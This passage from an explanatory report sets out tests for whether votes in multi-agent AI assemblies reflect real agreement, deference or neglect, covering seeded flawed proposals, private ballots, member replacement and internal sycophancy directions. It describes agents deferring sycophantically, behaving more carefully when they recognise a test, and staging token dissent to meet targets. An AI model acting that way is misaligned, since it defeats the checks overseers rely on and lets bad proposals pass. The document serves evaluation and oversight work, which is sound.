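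The test runs each panel five times, so it can detect only large effects. If the panel approved the trial in all five runs without a finance director and in two of five runs with one, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about one time in six.

A new member can change other votes by breaking unanimity. Wang and Koch placed an agent in a group with three others that argued for assigned positions. The more capable models tended to hold their view against a two-to-one majority but give way when all three opposed them, and one model became firmer when it had a single ally. An operator who replaces one member and sees several others start voting no should repeat the run with a new member that votes no without giving reasons. If the others still follow, they are responding to the vote rather than to an argument.

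### What each reading predicts

The table assumes a clear case of each reading. Its last column marks the two readings that predict the same result.

| Test | Real agreement | Deference | Neglect | Same prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeded proposals | Members reject most | Members approve when the author or early voters do | Members approve most | Deference and neglect |
| A motion and its opposite | At most one passes | Both pass if each has a backer | Both pass | Deference and neglect |
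| An altered clause | Votes change | Votes stay the same if the sponsor does | Votes stay the same | Deference and neglect |
| Private and public ballots | Votes match | Support is weaker in private | Votes match | Real agreement and neglect |
| Another sponsor | Votes stay the same | Votes follow the sponsor | Votes stay the same | Real agreement and neglect |
| One member replaced | Other votes stay the same | Other votes change if members followed the one replaced | Other votes stay the same | Real agreement and neglect |

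To tell agreement, deference and neglect apart, an operator needs at least two tests, one that changes the proposal's text and one that changes who backs it. Members whose votes change only with the text are probably judging for themselves, while those whose votes change only with the backers are deferring. If neither change affects the votes, the members are probably voting out of habit.

Votes may also depend on both a proposal's content and other members' votes. If nine members follow one careful reader, the assembly rejects the flawed proposals planted as a test and looks careful. Private ballots would reveal the problem, because the nine would approve those proposals, or split, when they voted alone.

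### Signals inside the model

Operators who can inspect a model while it runs have another source of evidence. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, looked for internal differences between a model that agrees sycophantically and one that agrees because the user is right. Their method had four steps:

1. They collected arithmetic problems and simple facts that the model answered correctly when asked neutrally.
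2. A user made a true or false claim about each, such as that 18 − 12 is 5. Agreement with a true claim counted as genuine and agreement with a false one as sycophantic.
3. They recorded the model's internal activity, a long list of numbers at each of its layers. They averaged the lists for examples with a behaviour and for examples without it, and subtracted one average from the other. The result is a direction that represents the behaviour.
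4. They added a direction to the model's activity while it answered, to see whether the behaviour changed.

In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost identical (a similarity of 0.99, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). By layer 25 the similarity had fallen to 0.07. Between layers 20 and 30, the directions separated the two kinds of agreement with a score above 0.97, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

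Adding the sycophantic direction changed the rate of sycophantic agreement by 16.6 percentage points, averaged over the layers, while no other measured behaviour changed by more than about 1 point on average. The effect was weaker on harder questions that the model didn't necessarily know the answers to, but the direction still changed sycophantic agreement about 4.5 times as much as the other behaviours.

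The experiment's labels depended on whether the user's claim was true, so the direction may partly reflect the model recognising a false statement. Many of an assembly's proposals are neither true nor false, and its members respond to other agents and their votes rather than to a user. The study also had no category for an agent that agrees without having considered the claim, so it doesn't show how to detect neglect. The method requires access to a model's internals, which companies such as Anthropic don't give to ordinary customers.

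An operator with access to a model's internal activations could use the other tests to label its votes. The operator would label a vote deferential if it changed with the sponsor and genuine if it changed only with the text. Before relying on a direction found from these labels, the operator would need to check that it predicts test results on new proposals.

Ni and Zou looked for a different signal in their agents, using questions with an unstated intermediate step. For example, to name the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located, a model has to identify Spain, which nobody in the conversation mentioned. When Qwen3.5-4B gave in to its peers, the intermediate step was still detectable in its internal activity 85 percentage points more often than an unrelated fact was. The difference was 22 to 24 points in two other models and 3 points in Llama.

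A strong internal signal for an answer the agent no longer gives suggests that it is still working out that answer. A weak signal is little evidence that the agent changed its mind. When the researchers ordered agents to report a particular answer, the signal nearly vanished in three of the four models, although nobody had persuaded them. In the first round of open debate, votes read from inside the models were no more accurate than stated votes. An operator could use these readings to decide which votes to look into, but the readings shouldn't replace the votes.

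### Recognised tests, obvious flaws and staged dissent

Agents may recognise a test and behave more carefully than usual. A seeded proposal's style, timing or unfamiliar author can reveal that it was planted. To check for this, the operator can write a version of each seed without the flaw, in the same way as the original, then mix these versions with members' real proposals and ask a separate copy of the model to pick them out. If it does better than chance, something other than the flaws is revealing the test. Recognition would mostly make an assembly look better than it is, so a bad result is informative even if the agents knew they were being tested.

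Seeded flaws may also be easier to spot than real ones. An assembly that catches an arithmetic error in a budget may miss a law that slowly concentrates power in one member. The seeded flaws should therefore vary in difficulty, and some should copy flaws that people discovered only after a real proposal had passed. The copy that searches for faults alone gives a rough measure of difficulty. If it finds every seeded flaw, the set is too easy.

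Targets for dissent create a different problem, because members may object only to meet them. Suppose an operator wants the FOR share to fall within Akkil and colleagues' healthy band and replaces members that rarely vote no. Members might then take turns objecting, two to each proposal. In a town like Emergence AI's, that would bring the share into the band without stopping any bad proposals.

One response is to count only substantive objections. *Self-Evolving Coordination Protocol in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) describes a voting system in which an objection must name a concrete technical problem that others can check. A proposal can't pass until the objector withdraws the objection or accepts a documented answer to it. This rules out empty objections, though members can still meet a quota with real but trivial ones.

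A test that plants flawed proposals, or seeds, is harder to pass with staged dissent. An assembly that rejects one proposal in five at random approves 80% of sound proposals and 80% of seeds, so its d′ is 0. It can raise d′ only by rejecting flawed proposals more often than sound ones. An operator who sets targets should set them for d′ and the approval rate of seeds, and should keep writing new seeds so that members can't learn the old ones.

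### Which tests to run first

Private ballots are the easiest test to run. With ten members and 40 proposals, they take 400 short requests to a model and no new writing. Changing the sponsor takes little more work. Altered clauses and opposite motions take some writing, while seeds also need checking and a full discussion. Replacing each of the ten members in turn, with five runs per replacement, takes 50 runs of the whole assembly, plus some runs with no replacement for comparison. Tests inside the model come last because they need special access and skills.

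| Test, cheapest first | If the result is good | If the result is bad |
|---|---|---|
| Private ballots | Members don't need each other's votes to support the proposals, though they may approve everything | Count only the support that members give alone |
| Another sponsor | The names tried don't decide the vote | Check the proposals of the sponsors whom members follow |
| Altered clause or opposite motions | Members respond to the kinds of content tested | Don't count the vote as a check on that content |
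| Seeded proposals | Count the vote as a check on similar flaws, up to the measured rate | Keep or restore another check |
| One member replaced | No single member seems to control the result | Treat the members who follow another as repeating its vote |
| Signals inside the model | Slightly more confidence in results from the other tests | Look into the votes concerned |

If members approve both a law and its opposite, the operator already knows the vote is a poor safeguard and doesn't need to write 59 seeds. Seeds are worth writing if the assembly passes the quicker tests, because the operator can use them to estimate how many bad proposals are likely to get through. Suppose 1% of real proposals are bad and the assembly has rejected all of its 20 seeds. Its true approval rate for such proposals could still be as high as 14%, so it might let through up to 1.4 bad proposals in every thousand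 submitted, provided the real flaws are no harder to spot than the seeded ones.

That estimate applies only to the assembly the operator tested. A new model, a different prompt or a change in who votes first could alter the result, so the operator should repeat at least the tests that need the fewest resources after each change.
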